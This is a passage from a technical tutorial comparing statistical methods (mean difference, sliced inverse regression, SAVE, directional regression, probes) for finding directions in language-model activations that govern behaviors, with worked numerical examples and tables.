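$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta \;=\; \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.60\\1.28\end{pmatrix} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix}1.60\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entry is zero because $h_2$ differs between the groups only through its correlation with $h_1$. Any rule, noisy or not, gives the same two directions if it makes the behavior more likely as $h_1$ rises and does not depend on $h_2$. Collecting more prompts does not correct the mean difference, which converges to a direction 38.7 degrees from the correct one.

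In an activation with thousands of entries, many weak correlations can pull $\delta$ further from the true direction than one strong correlation. Suppose every entry has variance 1 and 100 of them each have a correlation of 0.2 with the one entry that matters. If we scale $\delta$ so that its component in the entry that matters is 1, its component in each of the 100 correlated entries is 0.2. Those 100 components together have length $0.2\sqrt{100} = 2$, so $\delta$ lies 63 degrees from the true direction.

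### When the mean difference is enough

The mean difference does lie in $S$ whenever multiplication by $\Sigma$ maps $S$ onto itself. This happens if $\Sigma$ is proportional to the identity matrix, because multiplying by it then only changes lengths. It also happens if eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ span $S$, because multiplying a vector in $S$ by $\Sigma$ then gives another vector in $S$. For example, if a cloud's long axis runs along $(1,1)$ and a behavior depends on $h_1+h_2$, the mean difference also runs along $(1,1)$.

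The second case is fragile when variances are very unequal, because $\delta$ can point far from $S$ even if $S$ is close to an eigenvector. For example, if two uncorrelated entries have variances 1 and 100 and the behavior depends on $h_1 + 0.1\,h_2$, the true direction $(1, 0.1)$ is within 6 degrees of an eigenvector. But $\delta$ is proportional to $\Sigma(1, 0.1)^\top = (1, 10)^\top$, which is nearly 79 degrees from the true direction.

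The covariance matters a good deal in real models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment in their family of directions were regularized versions of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. These were about 63 to 76 degrees from $\delta$ (a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46). They ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for $\delta$. We would expect this if $\delta$ lies well outside $S$, but the experiment doesn't identify $S$.

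### The algorithm

SIR turns the result about slice means into a procedure. Cai, Lin and Li (2019), in *Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets*, list the steps for data that are already whitened. With whitening included, they are:

1. Whiten. Use the sample mean $\hat\mu$ and sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ in place of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
2. Slice. Sort the prompts into $H$ slices by their labels, and let $p_s$ be the share of prompts in slice $s$.
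3. Average. Compute the mean $m_s$ of the whitened activations in each slice.
4. Take eigenvectors. Form the matrix
$$M \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{H} p_s\, m_s m_s^\top$$
and keep the eigenvectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Transform back. The estimated directions for raw activations are $\hat\beta_j = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}w_j$.

The last step, the second multiplication by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, is easy to forget. In the example with correlation 0.8, the eigenvector is proportional to $(2, 1)$, which is still 26.6 degrees from the correct direction, $(1, 0)$, until this step corrects it.

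*Overlapping Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (2018) writes the same calculation without whitening, as the generalized eigenvalue problem

$$\Gamma\beta = \lambda\,\Sigma\beta,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the slice means. This form makes the eigenvalues easy to interpret. Each $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in the score $\beta^\top h$ that comes from differences between slices, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is about 0.64. The first SIR direction maximizes this share, and for that reason Li considered the output useful as a description even without linearity: it consists of the linear combinations of the predictors that one can best predict from the outcome.

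If the label is a category, each category is a slice. For a continuous score, SIR cuts the range at quantiles so that each slice has roughly the same number of prompts, as *A selective review of sufficient dimension reduction for multivariate response regression* (2022) explains. According to *Overlapping Sliced Inverse Regression*, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts, even with as many as $n/2$ slices of two prompts each. This result assumes that the number of dimensions stays fixed as the sample grows, but language-model activations often have more dimensions than there are prompts.

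### A binary label gives one direction

With two slices, the overall mean of the whitened data is zero, so $\pi m_1 + (1-\pi)m_0 = 0$. The two slice means therefore lie on one line through the origin, and the matrix in step 4 simplifies to

$$M \;=\; \pi(1-\pi)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\delta\,\delta^\top\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

A matrix of this form has at most one eigenvalue above zero. The corresponding eigenvector is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, which step 5 turns into $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. SIR with a binary label therefore returns one direction, or none if $\delta$ is zero, regardless of how many dimensions $S$ has.

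That direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier much older than SIR. Fisher's method picks the score for which the variance between groups is largest relative to the variance within them. If this ratio is $r$, the quantity that SIR maximizes, the between-group share of the total variance, is $r/(1+r)$. The share increases whenever $r$ does, so the same direction maximizes both. Textbooks usually write the discriminant as $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the groups. Because

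$$\Sigma \;=\; \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

the two covariance matrices differ only along $\delta$, and $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ are the same vector up to length. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) uses this connection to study how single observations affect SIR when the outcome is a category.

In one important case, one direction is all there is. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$, the ratio of their densities is

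$$\log\frac{f_1(h)}{f_0(h)} \;=\; \delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}h + \text{constant},$$

and $S$ is exactly the line through $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$. The linearity condition then holds automatically, even though the combined cloud has two centers and isn't elliptical. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* adds that with a categorical outcome and normal predictors in each category, SIR gives the maximum likelihood estimate of $S$. When the groups have different covariances, quadratic terms appear in the density ratio, and $S$ may contain directions along which the group means don't differ at all.

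### What more slices add

With $H$ slices, the weighted slice means still sum to zero, so they span at most $H-1$ dimensions. Ten slices of a graded score can reveal up to nine directions, if $S$ has that many dimensions.

Suppose again that a hostility score is zero unless $h_1$ is positive and otherwise increases with $h_2$. We assume the two entries are uncorrelated Gaussians with variance 1, so whitening is unnecessary. The prompts that score zero form one slice, and the mild and severe halves of the rest form two more.

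| Slice | Share of prompts | Mean of $h_1$ | Mean of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Mild | 1/4 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Severe | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The matrix $M$ for these slices has eigenvalue 0.64 along $h_1$ and 0.32 along $h_2$, so SIR recovers the whole plane.

Now suppose the researcher records only whether a response is severely hostile. The mean of the severe group is $(0.80, 0.80)$ and the mean of all the others is about $(-0.27, -0.27)$, so SIR returns the line through $(1,1)$. This line lies in $S$ but covers only one of its two dimensions. The activations $(3,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same projection onto the line, but only the second produces severe hostility. More prompts would make the estimate of $(1,1)$ more precise, but SIR would still miss the other direction.

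In a comment on a classification method by Yao, Wu and Zou, Biau and Levrard describe the same limitation and how the method addresses it. The method replaces the label with the probability $\Pr(Y=1\mid h)$, which varies continuously and so allows many slices without changing the central subspace.

With a language model, a researcher could approximate it by sampling, say, 20 responses to each prompt and recording the share that show the behavior. This helps only if responses to the same prompt vary. If the model either always refuses or always answers each request, every share is 0 or 1 and there are still only two slices.

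### Behaviors on both sides of the mean

SIR can also fail when $S$ has only one dimension. Suppose a model answers when some "harmfulness" coordinate is low, refuses when it is high, and asks a clarifying question when it is in between, and we label the clarifying questions 1 and everything else 0. If the coordinate is distributed symmetrically around its mean, both groups have the same average, so $\delta$ is zero. Whitening doesn't help, because $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is then zero too.

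In a finite sample the two averages never agree exactly, so subtracting them always gives a nonzero vector. Once rescaled to unit length, a vector that is only noise looks like any other steering vector. Its SIR eigenvalue may indicate that it is noise, but only if the researcher has enough prompts to tell a small eigenvalue from a large one.

A finer label sometimes solves the problem. The researcher could record answers, questions and refusals as three categories. If each makes up a third of the responses and the coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, the slice means along it are −1.09, 0 and 1.09, and SIR finds the direction easily. This works because the model responds differently at the two extremes. If it responded the same way at both, no label based on its responses could separate them, and the estimator would have to use variances.

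How close to symmetric must a behavior be before SIR fails? Cook and Weisberg simulated 120 observations of two uncorrelated Gaussian predictors, with the outcome

$$y = \left(m + \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^{2}.$$

When $m=0$, the outcome is symmetric and the SIR direction was 87.8 degrees from the true direction, close to the maximum possible error of 90 degrees. The error fell to 13.0 degrees with $m=0.25$, 7.2 with $m=0.5$, and 0.6 with $m=8$. Each figure comes from a single sample, but a slight asymmetry appears to be enough for SIR to approximate the true direction when there are only two predictors. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the same weak signal would have to be distinguished from sampling noise in every other direction.

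The problem is well known and has several names. *Continuous inverse regression* (2014) mentions the term "SIR pathology," and Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) call it inverse mean degeneracy in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence*.

Li's theory handles this with a second assumption, that the slice means span as many dimensions as $S$ has. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (2015) calls this the coverage condition. The clarifying questions and the severe-hostility label both violate it. Linearity can still hold in both cases, so a researcher who checks only linearity will not notice that anything is missing.

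### Patterns and filters

In the example with correlation 0.8, the mean difference gave weight to an entry that had no bearing on the behavior. It can also give no weight to an entry that matters. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording of brain activity from two channels. The first picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are $(1,-1)$, even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

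They call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and how strongly the signal appears in each channel its *pattern*, which is $(1,0)$ here. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a large weight may only be cancelling noise. They were motivated by the worry that a surgeon might read a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain function is located.

For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues prove that the two are related by

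$$a \;\propto\; \Sigma w,$$

where $a$ is the pattern and $w$ the filter. If we put in the SIR direction $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, we get $a\propto\delta$. The mean difference is thus the pattern that goes with SIR's filter. They are proportional only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, as it is when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

A second example from the same paper has the numbers to go with this. Two groups have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$ and share the covariance matrix

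$$\Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean difference lies along $(1,0)$ and the linear discriminant along $(1,2)$. The discriminant gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, even though the second channel's average is the same in both groups. The second channel alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the label, but including it raises the correlation from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92 with both.

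In both examples, the central subspace is the line spanned by the filter, which is $(1,0)$ in the first and $(1,2)$ in the second. The examples differ in how the data arise. In the first, where the correlation is 0.8, the activation causes the behavior, and the filter identifies the entry responsible. In the second, from Haufe and colleagues, the label comes first and shifts one channel, and the pattern identifies that channel.

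A language model has both kinds of dependence, because the prompt shapes the activation and the activation shapes the response. If the label describes the prompt, $\delta$ estimates the average change in the activation associated with the labeled property. If the label describes the response and there is no confounding, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ estimates a direction that the later layers depend on. Even then, $\delta$ may be the better vector to add, because it changes the activation the way real examples of the behavior do.

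### Probe weights

Many researchers take directions from a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Some probes are SIR under another name. Least squares regression of a 0-or-1 label on $h$ gives the weights

$$\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(h,Y) \;=\; \pi(1-\pi)\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

which is the SIR direction again.

Logistic regression, the most common choice, fits its weights to all the training activations, whereas the mean difference depends only on the two group centers, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out. Sadeghi and Becker note that for Gaussian groups with a common covariance, logistic regression has the same population direction as the linear discriminant. But when there are more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors separate the training groups perfectly. As the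 penalty on large weights shrinks, logistic regression tends toward the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which need not be close to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for interventions on language models, accordingly tests the mean difference, logistic regression and the linear discriminant as separate methods.

Probe weights also change much more than mean differences when the training data change. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. Their median cosine was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, although any two versions shared about three quarters of their training data. The median cosine was 0.99 for both the mean difference and the pattern computed from the probe's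 weights.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) used a harder test, comparing directions estimated from two halves of the data that covered different topics. On English text, with last-token activations, agreement in the E2B model was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for logistic probes. In E4B, it was 0.877 and 0.676. In Yoruba, neither method gave a reproducible direction in E2B, with agreement of 0.105 for mean differences and −0.016 for probes. The study didn't repeat the comparison at the layers where probes are most stable, so it may understate the agreement they can reach.

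A stable estimate can still be inaccurate. In the example with correlation 0.8, mean differences from different large samples would agree almost perfectly but still be 38.7 degrees off. The mean difference is stable because it requires estimating only $d$ averages per group, while a filter also depends on the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for $d = 4{,}096$. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the first step of SIR is impossible without some modification.

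A common modification is to add a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry, and Sadeghi and Becker built their range of directions this way:

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta .$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and $w_\lambda$ is the mean difference. With too few examples, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, $w_\lambda$ approaches the part of $\delta$ orthogonal to all variation within the training groups, rather than the discriminant. All training examples in a group have the same score along that direction, so the separation looks perfect in the training data whether or not it holds on other data. In all six combinations of model and concept, the detectors that did best on held-out text had a $\lambda$ between about one and three times the average within-group variance per dimension.

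## SAVE and directional regression, which use second moments

If a behavior appears at both extremes of an activation coordinate, activations with and without the behavior can have the same mean, but those with it are more spread out. Their second moments (averages of squares and products, such as variances and covariances) therefore differ even when the means don't. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) and directional regression use second moments to find directions that the mean difference and SIR miss. Both methods require a stronger assumption than SIR does, and the researcher must estimate a whole covariance matrix for each slice instead of only a mean.

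### The constant variance condition

The condition is simplest for whitened activations $z$. Let $P$ be the projection matrix onto the whitened central subspace, $\Sigma^{1/2}S$. The linearity condition then becomes

$$E[z \mid Pz] = Pz,$$

so among activations with the same projection, the average position outside the subspace is zero. The constant variance condition adds that $\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Pz)$ is the same matrix for every value of $Pz$.

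Given linearity, there is only one matrix it can be. The total covariance of $z$ is the identity matrix $I$, and it equals the average of $\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Pz)$ plus the covariance of $Pz$, which is $P$. Hence

$$\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Pz) = I - P .$$

For raw activations, where the columns of $B$ span $S$, the condition that Liu and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$\operatorname{Var}(h\mid B^\top h) \;=\; \Sigma - \Sigma B(B^\top\Sigma B)^{-1}B^\top\Sigma .$$

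Under this condition, moving along $S$ may change the mean of the remaining coordinates but not their spread around it. Gaussian activations always satisfy the condition, but other distributions can too, because Li and Wang require it only for $S$. Ghojogh and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a normal distribution, which would be right if it had to hold for every subspace.

### From slice covariances to SAVE

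The same division of the covariance works within a slice. Once we know $Pz$, the label tells us nothing more about $z$, so $E[z\mid Pz, Y] = Pz$ and $\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Pz,Y) = I-P$. Averaging over the activations with label $Y$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Y) \;=\; (I-P) + P\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Y)\,P .$$

Subtracting both sides from $I$ leaves

$$I-\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Y) \;=\; P\,\bigl(I-\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Y)\bigr)\,P .$$

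In every direction at right angles to the whitened central subspace, each slice therefore has variance 1, just like the whole dataset. Any departure from 1, and any new correlation, lies inside the subspace. SAVE collects these departures in the matrix

$$M_{\text{SAVE}} \;=\; E\bigl[(I-\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Y))^2\bigr].$$

Without the square, a slice that is too wide could cancel one that is too narrow. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) points out that the unsquared average, $E[I-\operatorname{Var}(z\mid Y)]$, is the covariance matrix of the slice means. SIR already uses this matrix, $M$, so averaging without squaring would add nothing to SIR.

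The procedure differs from SIR only in what it computes for each slice:

1. Whiten the activations and sort them into slices by label, as for SIR.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $V_s$ of the whitened activations in each slice, measured around that slice's own mean.
3. Form $\sum_s p_s (I-V_s)^2$, where $p_s$ is the share of prompts in slice $s$.
4. Keep the eigenvectors $w_j$ with the largest eigenvalues.
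5. Multiply each by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to get directions for raw activations.

### Comparing pairs of activations

Directional regression compares activations with each other instead of comparing each slice with the whole. Take two prompts independently, with whitened activations $z$ and $\tilde z$ and labels $Y$ and $\tilde Y$, and define

$$A(Y,\tilde Y) \;=\; E\bigl[(z-\tilde z)(z-\tilde z)^\top \mid Y,\tilde Y\bigr].$$

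If the labels carried no information about the activations, $A$ would be $2I$, because the difference between two independent quantities of variance 1 has variance 2. The directional regression matrix measures the departures from this value:

$$M_{\text{DR}} \;=\; E\bigl[(2I-A)^2\bigr].$$

For a prompt in slice $s$ and another in slice $t$, multiplying out the product gives

$$2I-A \;=\; (I-V_s)+(I-V_t)-(m_s-m_t)(m_s-m_t)^\top ,$$

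where $m_s$ and $m_t$ are the slice means. The first two terms lie in the whitened central subspace by the argument for SAVE, and the third does by the argument for SIR, so the eigenvectors of $M_{\text{DR}}$ with nonzero eigenvalues lie there as well.

Computing $A$ from individual pairs would be slow, since 10,000 prompts form about 50 million pairs. Li and Wang show that the matrix can be rewritten in terms of slice averages, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of prompts:

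1. Whiten and slice as before.
2. For each slice, compute the mean $m_s$ and the average $R_s$ of $zz^\top$. Unlike $V_s$, the matrix $R_s$ measures spread around the overall mean, so $R_s = V_s + m_sm_s^\top$.
3. Compute SIR's matrix $M=\sum_s p_s\,m_sm_s^\top$, and then
$$M_{\text{DR}} \;=\; 2\sum_s p_s\,(R_s-I)^2 \;+\; 2M^2 \;+\; 2\operatorname{tr}(M)\,M ,$$
where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$.
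4. Keep the leading eigenvectors and multiply them by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$.

### A behavior at both extremes

Suppose the entries of $h$ are independent standard normal variables and the behavior is present exactly when $|h_1|$ exceeds 0.6745. The behavior then occurs on half of the prompts. Every coordinate of $h$ has mean zero both when the behavior is present and when it is absent, so the mean difference and SIR's eigenvalue are both zero.

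The variances are very different. Along $h_1$, the variance is 1.857 in the group with the behavior and 0.143 in the group without it. Each differs from 1 by 0.857, so SAVE's eigenvalue along $h_1$ is

$$\tfrac12(1-1.857)^2+\tfrac12(1-0.143)^2 \;=\; 0.735 .$$

Along every other coordinate, both variances are 1 and the eigenvalue is 0.

For directional regression, a quarter of the pairs consist of two prompts with the behavior, and for these $2-A$ along $h_1$ is $2(1-1.857)=-1.714$. Another quarter consist of two prompts without it, and for these the value is $+1.714$. The remaining half contain one prompt of each kind, and $2-A$ is zero because the two variances' departures from 1 cancel. The eigenvalue is therefore $\tfrac12(1.714)^2 = 1.47$, twice SAVE's.

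Suppose instead that the behavior is present when $h_1$ is above 0. The group means are 0.798 and −0.798, and the variance within each group is 0.363. SIR's eigenvalue is 0.637. SAVE's is $(1-0.363)^2 = 0.405$. SAVE also finds the direction because splitting the activations at zero leaves each half with less variance than the whole. Directional regression's eigenvalue is 1.62. The three methods' eigenvalues are on different scales, so they show whether each method can find the direction but can't be compared to judge which method is most accurate.

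Second moments also reveal directions that matter only in combination. Suppose a behavior appears when $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign. Each coordinate has the same mean and variance whether or not the behavior appears, so SIR finds no directions. But the covariance between the coordinates is 0.637 when the behavior appears and −0.637 when it doesn't. The central subspace is the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and SAVE's eigenvalue is 0.405 for every direction in that plane.

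### Weak shifts in the mean

SAVE can find a difference in means, but it gives weak differences very little weight. Suppose two groups have different means along a whitened direction $w$ and the same variance within each group. If SIR's eigenvalue is $\lambda$, a share $\lambda$ of the total variance along $w$ lies between the groups, and the variance within each group is $1-\lambda$. SAVE's eigenvalue is then

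$$\bigl(1-(1-\lambda)\bigr)^2 = \lambda^2 .$$

Squaring reduces the value for a strong shift from 0.637 to 0.405, but reduces the value for a weak shift from 0.1 to 0.01. With 100 prompts in each group, the weak shift moves each group mean by more than three standard errors but lowers each group's variance by less than one standard error.

A weak difference in spread can outrank such a shift. If a second direction has group variances of 1.2 and 0.8 and no difference in means, its SAVE eigenvalue is 0.04, four times that of the first. *On the Properties of the SAVE Directions* reports more generally that these directions overemphasize differences in dispersion between groups and ignore differences in location. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* adds that SAVE performs worse than SIR when there are few observations.

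Directional regression partly corrects the imbalance. With two groups of equal size, its eigenvalue is $4\lambda^2$ for a pure shift and twice SAVE's for a pure difference in spread. In the example above, the shift gets 0.04 and the difference in spread gets 0.08, so the shift still ranks second, but the ratio is two instead of SAVE's four.

The improvement can be larger for a graded score because of the term $2\operatorname{tr}(M)\,M$. Suppose the score shifts the mean along two directions, with SIR eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.05, and the covariance within each slice is the same. SAVE's eigenvalues are then 0.25 and 0.0025, a ratio of 100. In directional regression, this term contributes 0.55 and 0.055, which preserves SIR's ratio of ten. This benefit doesn't arise with a binary label, because the mean shifts along only one direction.

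With unlimited data, these weights wouldn't change the subspace. Li and Wang prove that the SAVE and directional regression matrices span the same subspace, and they cite an earlier result by Ye and Weiss that this subspace always contains the one SIR finds. Any advantage of directional regression over SAVE therefore comes from greater accuracy with finite data.

### Simulations and handwritten digits

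Li and Wang measured this accuracy with a graded outcome that depended on two directions out of 20. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 500 Gaussian observations and cut the outcome into ten slices. The table shows the average squared distance between the projection matrices of the true and estimated planes. This distance is 0 for a perfect estimate, 4 for a plane at right angles to the true one, and 3.6 on average for a randomly chosen plane.

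| How the outcome depends on the two directions | SIR | SAVE | Directional regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symmetric, one roughly monotone | 1.74 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Both roughly monotone | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| Both symmetric | 3.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| One roughly monotone, one affecting only the noise | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.66 |

Directional regression had the lowest error of the three in every row, but its advantage was large only when the outcome had both a symmetric and a monotone part. No method did well in the second row. The two monotone effects there are nearly straight lines, so the outcome depends almost entirely on one combined direction and little on the other direction in the plane.

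These results depend on the relative strengths of the two parts. Cook and Forzani (2008), in *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, repeated the first simulation with an increasingly strong symmetric part. As that part came to dominate, both SAVE and directional regression had trouble finding the monotone direction. In a simpler simulation with one linear effect among eight predictors, both deteriorated quickly as the effect weakened, though directional regression did better than SAVE. SIR remained accurate at weaker effects than either. A researcher who expects a weak but ordinary shift in the mean should therefore not replace SIR with either method.

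Li and Wang compared SIR and SAVE on 780 handwritten zeros and 719 nines, with each digit recorded as 16 numbers that give the positions of points on it. SIR returned one direction, the most it can find with two groups, and that direction separated the digits well by location. The first three SAVE directions showed a difference in spread but did not separate the groups by location.

Directional regression found differences in both mean and variance. Its first direction was close to SIR's, and the nines varied much more than the zeros along the next two. A digit that is halfway between the groups along the first direction but far from the center along the others is probably a nine, which we couldn't tell from SIR's single score. However, the experiment had almost 100 observations per dimension. Matching that ratio for an activation with 4,096 entries would take about 400,000 prompts.

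### What a binary label leaves to estimate

For a binary label, the matrices that SAVE squares have a simple structure. Let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the whitened covariances of the two groups and $d=\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$ the whitened mean difference. The total covariance is

$$I \;=\; \pi V_1+(1-\pi)V_0+\pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top,$$

and rearranging it gives

$$I-V_1 = (1-\pi)(V_0-V_1)+\pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top,$$
$$I-V_0 = \pi(V_1-V_0)+\pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top .$$

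Both matrices are combinations of $V_1-V_0$ and $dd^\top$, and we can recover these two terms from the matrices. SAVE and directional regression therefore find exactly the subspace spanned by the SIR direction and the columns of $V_1-V_0$. With a binary label, the difference in means gives at most one direction, but the difference in covariances can give more, since $V_1-V_0$ can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are dimensions.

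Cook and Lee's study of binary outcomes introduced a method called difference of covariances, which uses the second of these ingredients. It finds the behavior that occurs at both extremes, because the two groups' variances along $h_1$ differ by 1.714. It misses the one-sided behavior, because both groups have the same variance, 0.363.

A researcher can estimate the two ingredients separately, keeping $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ as the first direction and then adding the leading eigenvectors of $V_1-V_0$, ranked by absolute eigenvalue. This retains the mean-shift direction even when the shift is weak compared with the differences in spread. Cook and Forzani note that statisticians have often combined SIR and SAVE directions informally in this way, with satisfactory results.

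### Gaussian groups with different covariances

If each group is Gaussian with its own mean and covariance, the central subspace has an explicit form. Write $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ for the group covariances and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the means. The log of the density ratio, which determines the probability of the behavior, is

$$\log\frac{f_1(h)}{f_0(h)} = -\tfrac12\,h^\top(\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1})\,h + (\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1-\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0)^\top h + \text{constant}.$$

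Cook and Forzani's general theorem for Gaussian groups implies that, for two groups,

$$S \;=\; \operatorname{span}\bigl\{\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta,\;\; \Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\bigr\},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the groups and the span includes every column of the second matrix. When the covariances are equal, that matrix is zero and $S$ reduces to the line through the linear discriminant.

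For example, let every entry be independent with variance 1 in both groups, except that the variance of $h_2$ is 4 in the group with the behavior. Let the group means differ by 1 along $h_1$ and nowhere else, with the mean of the other group at zero. The log density ratio is then

$$h_1+\tfrac38\,h_2^2+\text{constant},$$

so $S$ is the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$. SIR finds only $h_1$, while SAVE and directional regression find both.

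The linearity and constant variance conditions hold automatically in this model. Li and Wang credit Cook and Lee with showing that SAVE recovers all of $S$ when the predictors are Gaussian within each group. A classifier that uses the quadratic formula above is called quadratic discriminant analysis. Pardoe, Cook and Yin's *Graphical tools for quadratic discriminant analysis* uses SAVE to plot the classifier's results because the two methods give equivalent directions. Estimating the inverse covariances is the hard part, and *Precision Matrix Regularization in Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Improved Quadratic Discriminant Classification* (2025) warns that this estimation becomes unstable when groups are small relative to the number of dimensions.

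Li and Wang later replaced the Gaussian requirement with a weaker one. Under the linearity and constant variance conditions, SAVE and directional regression recover all of $S$ if, along every direction in the whitened central subspace, either the average position or the average squared position depends on the label.

SAVE and directional regression can still miss a relevant direction. Suppose $h_1$ is standard normal and a behavior appears only when $|h_1|$ is between 0.5 and about 1.61. The groups with and without the behavior then both have mean 0 and variance 1 along $h_1$, so SIR, SAVE and directional regression all give this direction an eigenvalue of zero, even though $h_1$ completely determines the behavior. Li and Wang acknowledge that methods based on means and variances may do worse than others when the outcome rises and falls repeatedly along a direction.

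### The Fukunaga–Koontz transform

Researchers in pattern recognition arrived at a similar comparison of covariances by another route. The *Fukunaga–Koontz transform*, which dates from 1970, rescales two groups so that their weighted covariances add up to the identity matrix. In a version that centers each group on its own mean, the transformed matrices are

$$K_1=\pi\,\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_W^{-1/2}, \qquad K_0=(1-\pi)\,\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Sigma_0\Sigma_W^{-1/2},$$

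and $K_1+K_0=I$. If $K_1w=\kappa w$, then $K_0w=(1-\kappa)w$. The two groups therefore share the same eigenvectors, and a direction that accounts for much of the variation in one group accounts for little in the other. Contrastive covariance steering applies a related comparison to language-model activations.

When the group means coincide, $\Sigma_W$ equals $\Sigma$ and the transform has the same eigenvectors as SAVE. With groups of equal size, SAVE's eigenvalue is

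$$(1-2\kappa)^2 .$$

For the behavior at both extremes, $\kappa$ is 0.929, and the formula again gives 0.735. SAVE puts directions with $\kappa$ near 0 and near 1 together at the top of one list, whereas the transform keeps them separate. The transform therefore shows which group is more spread out along each direction, which SAVE hides by squaring.

SAVE and the transform give different results when the group means differ. For the one-sided behavior, the two groups have identical covariances, so $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the transform detects no difference. SAVE does detect one, because it compares each group with the whole dataset, whose covariance includes the gap between the means. Centering both groups on the overall mean wouldn't help the transform, because the average of $h_1^2$ is 1 in both groups.

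### Related estimators

Principal Hessian directions, which Li published in 1992, is a method for finding curvature in the expected outcome. Ghojogh and colleagues show how to estimate the average second derivatives of the expected outcome for Gaussian activations from the matrix $E[(Y-E[Y])\,zz^\top]$. For a binary label, this matrix equals $\pi(1-\pi)(R_1-R_0)$, which compares the two classes' spread around the overall mean. The method finds the behavior that occurs at both extremes but misses the one-sided behavior, because the positive and negative curvature on the two sides of the threshold cancel.

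Likelihood-acquired directions, Cook and Forzani's own method, chooses the subspace that makes the data most probable if each slice is Gaussian. For a single whitened direction $w$ of length one, the quantity to maximize is, up to a constant,

$$L(w) = -\tfrac12\sum_s p_s\log\bigl(w^\top V_s w\bigr).$$

With unlimited data, the method recovers the same subspace as SAVE and directional regression. But for a weak mean shift, $L$ is about $\lambda/2$, which is proportional to SIR's eigenvalue rather than its square. This helps explain why the method found weak linear effects about as well as SIR in Cook and Forzani's simulations, and still found the monotone direction when the symmetric part dominated.

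The table compares the methods on four binary behaviors with groups of equal size. Two of these use the directions compared earlier: the weak shift, which has a SIR eigenvalue of 0.1, and the weak spread, which has group variances of 1.2 and 0.8. The last row gives values of $L$ and the others give eigenvalues, so numbers can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Both extremes | One-sided | Weak shift | Weak spread |
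|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0 | 0.637 | 0.10 | 0 |
| SAVE | 0.735 | 0.405 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Directional regression | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Principal Hessian directions | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
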